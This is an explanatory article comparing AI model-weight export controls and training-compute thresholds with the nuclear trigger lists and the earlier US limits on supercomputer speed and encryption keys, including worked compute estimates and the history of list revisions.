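# Model-weight export controls and compute thresholds compared with the nuclear trigger lists

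## Export-control lists, model weights and training compute

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, and to whom. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons-related uses. A machine tool, for example, can cut parts for cars or for missiles. Governments have to describe controlled items precisely enough that an exporter can check a product against the text before shipping it. Nuclear exporters did this with trigger lists, which are agreed lists of items that a supplier country will sell only if set conditions, mainly international inspection, apply in the receiving country.

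Since 2023 governments have tried to draw a comparable line around dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). They have based it on the computing power used to train a model, the performance of chips, the files that make up a model and, in June 2026, the names of two models. The United States introduced a control on unpublished model files in January 2025 and has since withdrawn it. Nuclear exporters faced the same drafting problem, but an AI model is a file of numbers, and it is much less obvious which property of the file makes it dangerous.

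### How a control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the American list of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The instructions for reading the list, in BIS's *Part 738*, amount to four steps: find the item's entry, look up the destination, see whether the two together require a licence, and check for an exception.

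Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives one of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9), and the letter after it gives one of five groups, from equipment (A) to technology (E). The 2025 entry for AI model weights was 4E091, where 4 stands for computers, E for technology, and 091 falls in the number range for national security. Exporters classify their own items. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, they can ask BIS to classify an item for them, but a wrong classification does not remove the need for a licence. Items that the regulations cover but that have no entry of their own are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence.

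The exporter next looks up the destination in the Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons behind a control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation. An "X" where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies.

BIS illustrates this with an invented entry, 2A000, and an exporter who wants to ship a $10,000 item to Chad. The entry has national-security and anti-terrorism controls that cover the item, and a nuclear control that covers only a different sub-paragraph. Chad has an "X" in the relevant national-security column but not in the anti-terrorism one, so the exporter needs a licence only because of the national-security control. The licence exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply, because its limit is $5,000. Another exception, for shipments to a certain group of countries, is available for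 this entry, but the exporter has to read its conditions before relying on it.

BIS also restricts exports based on who will receive an item and how they will use it, even if the item is not on the list. Technology and software that are already public mostly fall outside the regulations, with exceptions for some encryption software and some firearms files. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may therefore not need a licence.

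"Control" of a listed item can mean a ban on its export, a licence requirement or a condition. Under a licence requirement, an official must review and approve the particular sale before the export can take place. A condition allows the sale so long as something else holds, for instance that inspectors can visit the plant where the equipment ends up.

The American rules contain fewer flat bans than their vocabulary suggests. The EAR contain ten "general prohibitions", including one on embargoed countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes even the broadest of them as barring activities that lack its authorisation. A licence requirement can also amount to a ban if officials intend to refuse applications, which was roughly the position with 4E091. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained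 that an exporter would need a licence to send the listed model files anywhere in the world, and that BIS would start from a presumption of denial for every application. Licences can also carry conditions, and breaking them is a violation in its own right.

### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers in its file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training produces them. A model passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, the model makes a prediction, such as the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In the first stage, pre-training, developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.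 In the second stage, post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers, until it meets their specifications.

Running a finished model costs much less than training it. The research organisation RAND (2024) built its study of model security around this gap. Reproducing a leading model from scratch takes the data, chips and know-how that went into it, while someone who obtains the weights needs only the architecture (the layout of the layers) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and noted that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

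*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper by the technology company Meta, describes a language model with 405 billion weights, also called parameters. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single home-computer disk. Running it at that precision requires at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or fewer if the weights are stored at lower precision. Meta used 16,384 chips to train it.

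Most people who use AI never have a copy of the model's weights. They use a website, or software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users receive only the answer. The developer can filter requests and answers, keep records, and close accounts. None of these controls apply to someone with a copy of the weights, who could, in RAND's words, abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". The developer also has no reliable way to take the copy back.

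Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. Meta published the weights of its 405-billion-parameter model, which makes it open-weight. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and offers access to the model as a service.

Export controls on model weights do not cover foreign customers who use a model through a website, because those customers never receive the weights. A rule about access can cover them, but it may also affect many other users. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a June 2026 rule required a licence to provide two of Anthropic's hosted models to foreign persons. In response, the paper reports, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones.

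### Estimating training compute

A list entry for "powerful models" needs some test of power, and the most common has been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed. Training compute appeals to regulators partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out.

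The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes one token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. To learn from the token, the training algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or four operations. That gives six operations per weight per token:

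training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's paper gives the same figure. The formula leaves out some computation, mainly what is needed to relate distant parts of a long text to one another. When Erben and colleagues included it, they got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

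One can also check the number without knowing the model's design, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta's chips had a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If they achieved 40% of it, in the middle of the 20 to 60% range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, 16,384 of them would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the two methods agree reasonably well.

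The result is nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 operations set in the European Union's AI Act, but Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much computation to reach the threshold of 10^26 set in the 2025 American control on weights. Such thresholds also become outdated quickly. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

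The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula in an annex as an approximation for models that use all their weights on every token. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. An error of 30% either way would leave Meta's model between the two thresholds. For a model at 9 × 10^25, it could determine whether the higher threshold applies.

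A model's design can affect the compute estimate far more than measurement error does. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula should count only those active weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the figure for Meta's model, although the two models are almost the same size and were trained on similar amounts of text. Using all 400 billion weights would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly put Trinity Large above the European threshold.

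A compute threshold also requires rules about which computation to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who trains on privately generated synthetic text must count the computation used to generate it, including any discarded samples. But a developer who uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, need not count the computation used to train the original model. A model can therefore get much of its ability from a much larger one and still have a modest official total. The threshold depends on an accounting convention that someone has to write and keep up to date, even though it looks like the most objective kind of entry for a control list.

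### Four questions for each case

The attempts to draw a line, nuclear and AI alike, differ a great deal in form. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **What is on the list?** It may be a material, a machine, a chip above a certain speed, a file, a number of operations, or a product with a name.
2. **What does being on it set off?** Besides a ban, a licence requirement or a condition on the sale, some AI laws attach duties at home, such as testing a model and notifying a regulator.
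3. **Who agreed to it?** A list that one government writes alone can leave suppliers elsewhere free to sell the same thing. American entry codes sometimes show this: a "99" in the second and third digits marks a control that the United States applies on its own account.
4. **How do its keepers revise it?** BIS, for instance, has a set of temporary codes for items that seem to warrant control before anyone has settled where they belong. For AI this may turn out to be the hardest of the four, given that Meta's largest model of 2024 used less than half the computation that the biggest training runs probably reached a year later.

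## The nuclear trigger lists

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, allows trade in nuclear goods for peaceful purposes. Under Article III.2, members may supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards apply to the nuclear material there. A non-nuclear-weapon state is any country except the five that tested a bomb before 1967. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

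The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared" or list the equipment it covers. A complete reactor obviously qualifies, but it is harder to judge whether a pump, a steel tank or a block of very pure graphite does. Companies whose governments read the phrase strictly could lose orders to suppliers in countries that read it loosely.

### The Zangger Committee and its two memoranda

Fifteen supplier countries, some of which had not yet joined the treaty, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on what the treaty phrase meant. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, the members also wanted to agree on export procedures that kept commercial competition fair. They decided that the group would be informal and that its decisions would not be legally binding.

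In 1972 they agreed on two memoranda. Each government promised the others that it would apply them through its own export laws, and most also wrote to the IAEA, which published the texts in September 1974 as Information Circular 209 (INFCIRC/209). The committee now has 39 members, including the United States, Russia and China, according to its working paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

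Memorandum A covers nuclear material and takes its definitions from the IAEA's founding statute. "Source material" is natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. "Special fissionable material" is plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. Exports to any one country are exempt up to yearly limits of 500 kg of natural uranium, 1,000 kg of depleted uranium, 1,000 kg of thorium and 50 "effective grams" of special fissionable material.

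An effective gram is a unit weighted by how close the material is to weapons use. One gram of plutonium is one effective gram, while for enriched uranium the IAEA multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. Fifty effective grams is therefore 50 grams of plutonium, 1.25 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or 20 kg of the 5% uranium typical of power-reactor fuel.

Memorandum B covers equipment and non-nuclear materials such as graphite. It has a short list of headings and a long annex of "clarifications". The headings are now reactors, materials for reactors, and plants for five activities: reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel), making fuel, separating isotopes, producing heavy water, and converting uranium and plutonium between chemical forms.

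The annex repeats the phrase "especially designed or prepared" in entry after entry without defining it in general terms. The entries also describe the equipment, often with dimensions, materials or operating pressures. An exporter therefore has to consider both the designer's intent and the item's measurable properties. The entries are only examples, and every government reserves the right to demand safeguards for equipment the annex leaves out.

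### Where the numbers come from

Some entries are based on numbers that follow closely from physics. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope that fissions easily, so a reactor fueled with it must lose few neutrons. It needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite and heavy water both work, and a reactor that uses either can make plutonium without an enrichment plant.

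The IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), the current text of the list, covers graphite for reactor use with a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre and a purity "better than 5 ppm (parts per million) boron equivalent". Boron absorbs slow neutrons strongly. Its standard absorption value is 767 barns, compared with 0.0035 for carbon (a barn is the unit for how readily an atom captures a neutron). At these values, five parts per million of boron by weight would absorb about 1.2 times as many neutrons as the carbon around it, so graphite at the limit absorbs more than twice as many as pure carbon.

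Other impurities absorb neutrons too, so the annex gives a formula for converting each of them into boron:

boron equivalent = concentration × (σ of impurity × atomic mass of boron) / (σ of boron × atomic mass of impurity)

Here σ is the capture value in barns. One part per million of cadmium (2,520 barns, atomic mass 112) counts as about 0.32 parts per million of boron. Iron has little effect, since it would take nearly 8,000 parts per million to reach the limit. A laboratory can determine whether a block of graphite meets this specification without knowing anything about the buyer.

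Heavy water is water in which deuterium, the heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. In nature, there is about one deuterium atom for every 6,400 hydrogen atoms. The list covers deuterium compounds once the ratio exceeds 1:5,000, which is only slightly above the natural ratio, so almost any deliberately concentrated deuterium is covered. The quantity limit is 200 kg of deuterium atoms per country per year, or about a tonne of heavy water.

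Physics also shapes the entry for the rotor tube of a gas centrifuge, the spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes. The annex describes a wall speed of about 300 metres per second or more. The stress in a thin spinning cylinder equals its density times the square of its wall speed, so its maximum speed is the square root of its strength-to-density ratio. An ordinary structural steel with a strength of 0.5 gigapascals would burst at about 250 metres per second. The annex lists aluminium alloys with a strength of at least 0.46 gigapascals, which can reach about 400 metres per second, and maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel) with a strength of at least 1.95 gigapascals, which can reach about 490 metres per second.

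The exact cut-off is still a judgement. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) put it at 2.05 gigapascals for maraging steel. The limit was later lowered. Before that, a buyer could have used unlisted steel at the newer limit and given up only about 2% of the rotor's top speed.

### One export, step by step

Suppose a company in a Zangger Committee country wants to sell a coolant pump for a power reactor in a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT. The company first checks entry 1.7, which covers pumps especially designed or prepared to circulate a reactor's primary coolant. The note to the entry mentions elaborate seals to prevent leaks and certification to the nuclear section of an American engineering code. A pump with these features is on the list, but an ordinary industrial water pump is not.

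Before authorising the sale, the exporter's government must make it a condition of supply that nobody will divert nuclear material used or produced in that reactor to weapons. It must also satisfy itself that a safeguards agreement with the IAEA will apply, and obtain assurance that the buyer will not pass the pump on to another country outside the treaty unless the same conditions hold there. Memorandum B applies the safeguards to the nuclear material, so after the sale of a pump, inspectors check the reactor's fuel.

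If the buyer belongs to the NPT, it has already accepted safeguards on its nuclear material, so the seller has less to arrange. The entry still matters if the buyer later wants to re-export the pump.

A stricter condition applies if the seller's country also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a second, larger group of exporting countries. Since 1992 its members have required the buyer to accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities. A country with one uninspected plant therefore can't buy the pump, even if it opens the reactor in question to inspectors. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which contains the group's account of its rules, describes one large exception. In 2008 the members agreed to allow sales to India for civil facilities under safeguards, without changing any entry on the list.

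### The second group and the goods outside its list

The NSG was formed in response to India's nuclear explosion of May 1974. India had used a research reactor that Canada supplied without safeguards, because the deal predated the IAEA. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) shows from British archives that the Zangger Committee was badly placed to respond. France was a major exporter but had not joined the NPT and would not accept rules tied to it. The United States therefore brought seven governments together in London in 1975. They and eight others published their own guidelines and trigger list in 1978 as INFCIRC/254. The group now has 48 members.

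Both trigger lists apply the test of "especially designed or prepared", and their contents are similar. The NSG list also covers technology, such as designs and software. The Zangger Committee has less freedom because it interprets a treaty. When it copied heavy-water plants from the NSG list in 1977, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that these plants fell outside Article III.2 and that adding them would amount to changing the treaty. The three countries agreed to control the plants only under their NSG commitments.

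Neither list covered goods with ordinary industrial uses, which British officials called the "grey area". Pakistan's enrichment programme bought many such goods. A.Q. Khan, who ran it, had obtained centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO and knew its suppliers. He needed inverters, also called frequency changers, which convert mains electricity to the frequency a motor requires. A rotor 15 centimetres wide with a wall speed of 300 metres per second turns about 640 times a second, far above the mains frequency of 50 cycles a second. Inverters also drive lifts and many other machines, but only those with an unusually high output frequency suit a centrifuge.

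Stewart's account of the British response shows how slowly exporting countries could act when an item wasn't on the trigger list. Britain was suspicious of the purchases as early as 1976. It asked manufacturers to stop selling, and in October 1978 officials settled on a national export control. Pakistan had working centrifuges by that year. A trade official reluctantly agreed to the control, doubting that it would work and worrying about the cost to non-nuclear trade. Britain then approached other governments one by one, choosing countries that made inverters or might be able to. It couldn't use the NSG because the full group had stopped meeting in September 1977, largely over France's refusal to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

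The group did not meet again until 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought unlisted dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains, without naming Iraq, that the country used them to build trigger-list items at home. Suppliers had known about this kind of purchase for more than a decade. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on the problem, credited the Gulf War with creating the political support to act on it, but denied that Iraq had revealed anything new.

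A British minister told Parliament that 27 countries had adopted a separate list of dual-use equipment, materials and technology in Warsaw in April 1992 (Hansard, 1992).

### A rotor part and the machine tool that makes it

A centrifuge end cap is a disc 75 to 650 millimetres across, made of one of the strong materials listed in the annex. It is shaped to close the end of a rotor tube and hold the uranium gas in. It has little other use, so an inspector or customs officer with a drawing and a ruler could make a fair guess at its purpose.

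The machine tool that cut the disc gives no such clue, because it also makes ordinary parts and its designer may never have considered uranium. According to the NSG, dual-use items cannot meet the test of special design, so they fall outside the Zangger Committee's mandate. The dual-use list instead has to specify items by their performance, such as how accurately a machine positions its cutting tool.

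Defining controlled items by performance instead of purpose creates two problems. First, a performance limit catches a great deal of innocent trade, so the NSG words its dual-use entries narrowly and restricts them to items that are "significant" and "controllable". It treats this list as definitive, whereas the trigger list is illustrative, so a machine just below the stated accuracy is not listed. Second, performance limits become outdated, because a precise lathe becomes ordinary as factories improve, while a rotor does not. In the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.7/Part 2* (2006), governments announced changes to two of the machine-tool entries to reflect changes in technology.

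Even for items on the trigger list, a single object doesn't always reveal its purpose. According to the annex, the stationary parts of a centrifuge are easy to make and need no unusual materials, but a plant needs so many of them that the size of an order can reveal what they are for. The notes on heavy-water plants state that parts not especially designed for producing heavy water can still be combined into a system that is especially designed for it.

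For this reason, the NSG added a "catch-all" rule in 2004, under which governments should be able to control an unlisted item if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use it in a nuclear weapons programme. The rule covers goods that the drafters didn't think of, but it depends on somebody knowing about the buyer, which was Britain's position in 1976. In a separate study of the period after the Cold War, Stewart judges the reforms that followed Iraq too limited for the wider risks of nuclear-related trade.

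### Revisions from 1974 to 2025

The nuclear lists change over time. The Zangger Committee's working paper records thirteen rounds of changes between 1978 and November 2025, or about one every four years, plus a correction of minor errors in 2009. The treaty's review conferences encouraged these revisions, and in 1985 the members asked that improvements to the list take account of advances in technology.

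The first trigger list, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), covered enrichment in a single line, plus one sentence explaining that the entry included each major item of equipment. Enrichment now fills more than twenty pages. The table compares early entries with the current ones.

| Entry | Earlier text | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
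| Natural uranium, exempt amount | 500 kg a year (1974) | 500 kg a year |
| Deuterium | ratio above 1:5,000; over 200 kg a year (1974) | the same |
| Graphite, purity and density | better than 5 ppm; above 1.50 g/cm³ (1974) | the same |
| Graphite, quantity | over 30 tonnes a year (1974) | over 1 kg |
| Zirconium tubes for fuel | over 500 kg (1974) | over 10 kg |
| Reactor coolant pumps | for liquid metal only (1974) | for water, gas or liquid metal |
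| Reprocessing equipment | two items (1974) | five entries |
| Centrifuge rotor diameter | 75 to 400 mm (1990) | 75 to 650 mm |
| Frequency changers for centrifuges | 600 to 2,000 Hz, plus three further conditions (1990) | 600 Hz or more, plus one further condition |

The pump in the example above would have been off the list in 1974 if the reactor used water as its coolant. The frequency-changer entry shows how an overly exact description can leave gaps. In 1990 a device had to meet four conditions to be covered: output frequency, stability, low distortion and an efficiency above 80%. A device with an efficiency of 79% fell outside the entry, although it might still have been able to drive a centrifuge. The current text drops the conditions on distortion and efficiency, removes the upper limit on frequency and loosens the stability requirement.

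A similar problem affected dissolvers, the tanks where reprocessing plants dissolve used fuel in acid. From 1974 the list described them as "critically safe" tanks, for instance narrow or flat ones whose shape prevents a chain reaction in the liquid. That wording was still in the IAEA's *Communication of 24 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2017). But a plant can also prevent a chain reaction by dissolving small batches in a tank of ordinary shape. The committee broadened the entry in 2020, and under the current note the special shapes "are not a necessity". The old entry relied on a feature that dissolvers usually have but don't need. An AI rule based on training compute could fail in the same way if developers find a way to reach the same ability with less compute.

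Some revisions came long after the technology they covered. In February 1984, about six years after Pakistan had working centrifuges, the committee added detail on centrifuges to catch up with a decade of development. It made its largest expansion of the enrichment section in April 1994, adding detailed equipment lists for laser, chemical, electromagnetic and other methods.

The changes in the latest version, INFCIRC/209/Rev.6 of November 2025, mostly concern heavy water. It adds three production processes that use a catalyst to move deuterium between hydrogen and water. Developers first demonstrated them in the early 2000s, about two decades before they were added to the list. Two of the three are practical only as an addition to a large plant that makes hydrogen for other customers. The largest such plants could yield about 20 to 60 tonnes of heavy water a year as a by-product.

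Nearly all the equipment for these processes is standard in the chemical industry. The exception is a water-repellent platinum catalyst that is hard to make cheaply in bulk, and the committee based its new entry on it. Entry 6.10 covers complete columns that are filled with the catalyst, made of carbon steel or stainless steel, and able to work within stated ranges of pressure and temperature. Focusing on the catalyst is sensible, but the control will work only while the catalyst stays difficult to produce.

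Rev.6 also removes the entry for infrared analysers that measure the deuterium content of water. The committee concluded that the analysers used in heavy-water plants are not especially designed for them, so the entry had never met the treaty's test. A new note clarifies that heavy water is controlled only if it is for use in a reactor, which the exporting government must decide. Two identical drums of heavy water can therefore be treated differently depending on what their buyers plan to do with them. The committee had made the same clarification for graphite in 2020.

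The NSG revises its lists more often. A three-year review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments, and a standing group of technical experts now advises on entries that are missing or out of date. According to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the members publish agreed changes every year and send them to the IAEA every three years, most recently in April 2026. Each government chooses whether to follow the publication date or the IAEA date, so an exporter in one member country may have to obey a new entry well before a competitor in another.

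The definitions in Memorandum A have kept their substance throughout these changes. They rest on properties of atoms, which engineers can't alter. Plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium were the special fissionable materials in 1974 and still are, with the same exempt quantities. The purity of reactor graphite and the deuterium ratio are also unchanged, although the committee cut the quantity limit for graphite by a factor of 30,000.

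Equipment has changed because there are many ways to make the same material, and engineers keep finding more. A weapons programme can pick whichever method suits the suppliers it can reach, or buy general-purpose tools and build the listed parts itself. It still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, weigh and sample.

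## Earlier limits on computer speed and encryption key length

Before entry 4E091, the United States set numerical limits on exports of two other kinds of digital technology. From 1991 it restricted supercomputer exports by speed, and during the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software by key length. Officials raised the speed limit almost a thousandfold in eleven years, and in January 2000 they dropped the key-length limit for most commercial exports.

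### Two ways to rate a computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports of supercomputers, working from a list that named the ten or so fastest machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, reported that the terms were never published and that manufacturers came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a speed threshold.

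The measure of computer speed was composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It came from CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. An exporter adjusted each processor's operation rate for word length (the number of bits in each number handled), then combined the rates with some allowance for losses when processors work together. A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The calculation used only hardware specifications because CoCom's members didn't want a rating that depended on software. The drawback was that two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in how well they did a particular job.

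By the 2000s the formula ranked computers poorly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), cheap processors had gained multimedia instructions that perform many short operations, and counting these operations overstated the processors' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula also arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

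BIS therefore switched to adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). One teraflop here means 10^12 floating-point operations per second, and only 64-bit operations count:

APP = 0.9 × peak speed of vector processors + 0.3 × peak speed of other processors

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary machine at 2.5. BIS described the 0.3 weight for ordinary machines as a rough approximation of how the two types compared across a range of uses.

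Ignoring short operations made sense for weapons simulation, which needs high precision. But AI training relies heavily on 16-bit and shorter arithmetic, so the later limits on AI chips had to count short operations again.

### How fast the limit moved

The table gives the limits for countries such as China and Russia. The first two figures defined a "supercomputer", whose buyer had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance. Exporters needed a licence for anything above the later figures.

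| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |

The 1994 change appears in *Computers* (1994), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but settled on 1,500 in negotiations with Japan. Most of the later figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

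Between June 1991 and January 2002 the limit rose by a factor of 974, doubling about every 13 months on average. The civilian limit doubled roughly every 27 months between January 1996 and August 2000, then rose almost sevenfold in the next 17 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) lists seven revisions since 1993, whereas the Zangger Committee has changed its list about once every four years.

The limit kept changing after the switch to APP. A BIS rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* raised it again in 2016, following an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of about 40 countries that succeeded CoCom.

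### A test for whether a limit can work

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted to set the threshold by a method that other people could check and repeat. They argued that the policy rested on three premises: some important military problems require very fast computers, some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. If either of the first two is false, there is no reason for the policy, and if the third is false, the policy has no effect.

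The premises imply a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a determined buyer can get despite export controls, from domestic producers or because exporters can't keep track of it. Goodman and colleagues judged how hard a machine was to control by its size, its age, the number sold, the use of dealers, the price of the smallest version and the ease of upgrading. Silicon Graphics, for example, had sold several thousand of its Challenge servers, many through third parties. A customer could buy a small version below the limit and later add processor boards without the manufacturer knowing. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped.

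Military needs set the upper bound. The researchers asked specialists for the smallest computer on which they could usefully do a job, then looked up that computer's rating. A sensible limit is above the ratings of computers that can't be controlled and just below the rating needed for the least demanding of the remaining important jobs.

In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, including weather forecasting for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles. A limit of 7,000 would therefore give up very little more than a limit of 4,000. But the study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so it recommended a review at least every twelve months.

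The upper bound moves as well. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a job of a given size, while faster computers make new and larger jobs possible. By 1995, most of the work behind the two traditional reasons for the controls, nuclear weapons and codebreaking, needed less computing power than the lower bound. The study concluded that the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode was "no longer controllable".

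The limits the government set in January 1996 only partly followed this reasoning. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was at the top of the recommended range, but the military limit of 2,000 was below the study's lower bound. The military limit therefore depended on exporters knowing who the real user was.

GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report on that decision, found that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. Licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. The criticism of the evidence seems fair, and the study's researchers had also complained of poor data and a three-month schedule. This criticism doesn't count against the test, which would give a different answer with better data.

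### Clusters of ordinary machines

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a task over a network. Goodman and colleagues accepted that most clusters were uncontrollable, since they consisted of common workstations, standard network equipment and free software. They still left clusters out of the lower bound because the networks of the time were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, in both bandwidth and delay.

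Clusters handle image analysis well because the work divides into pieces that computers can process separately. Weather models are harder to divide because what happens in one area affects its neighbours, so the processors have to exchange data constantly. The study estimated that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes it examined could run at an adequate level on clusters or networks of computers that export controls could not effectively restrict.

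Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Military uses were plentiful, but it was getting hard to find one that strongly satisfied all three premises.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) went further and called the system ineffective. Using readily available parts, people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit set that August. The fastest mass-market processor at the time was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them would add up to 70,000. A research centre in India, one of the countries subject to the stricter limit, was running its own cluster.

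The comparison with 70,000 probably overstates what a cluster could do, because adding up the processors' ratings ignores the slow connections between them. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control effectively, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. Clusters had caught up with single machines on jobs that divide easily, but less completely on other jobs.

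By then the administration was using market forecasts to set the limit. It chose 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. Its report to Congress mentioned 22 military uses at or below the new limit, although the 1998 study had identified 172. The next increases relied on similar forecasts, not all of them sound. The administration justified 190,000 MTOPS by saying that ten companies would sell computers of about that speed by early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making such a computer.

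### Limits on encryption keys

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values and a 56-bit key about 7.2 × 10^16.

The US government wanted exported encryption to be weak enough for its intelligence agencies to break. Until the end of 1996 the State Department licensed most strong encryption as a munition, although from 1992 it gave quick approval to mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The Commerce Department then took over and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998.

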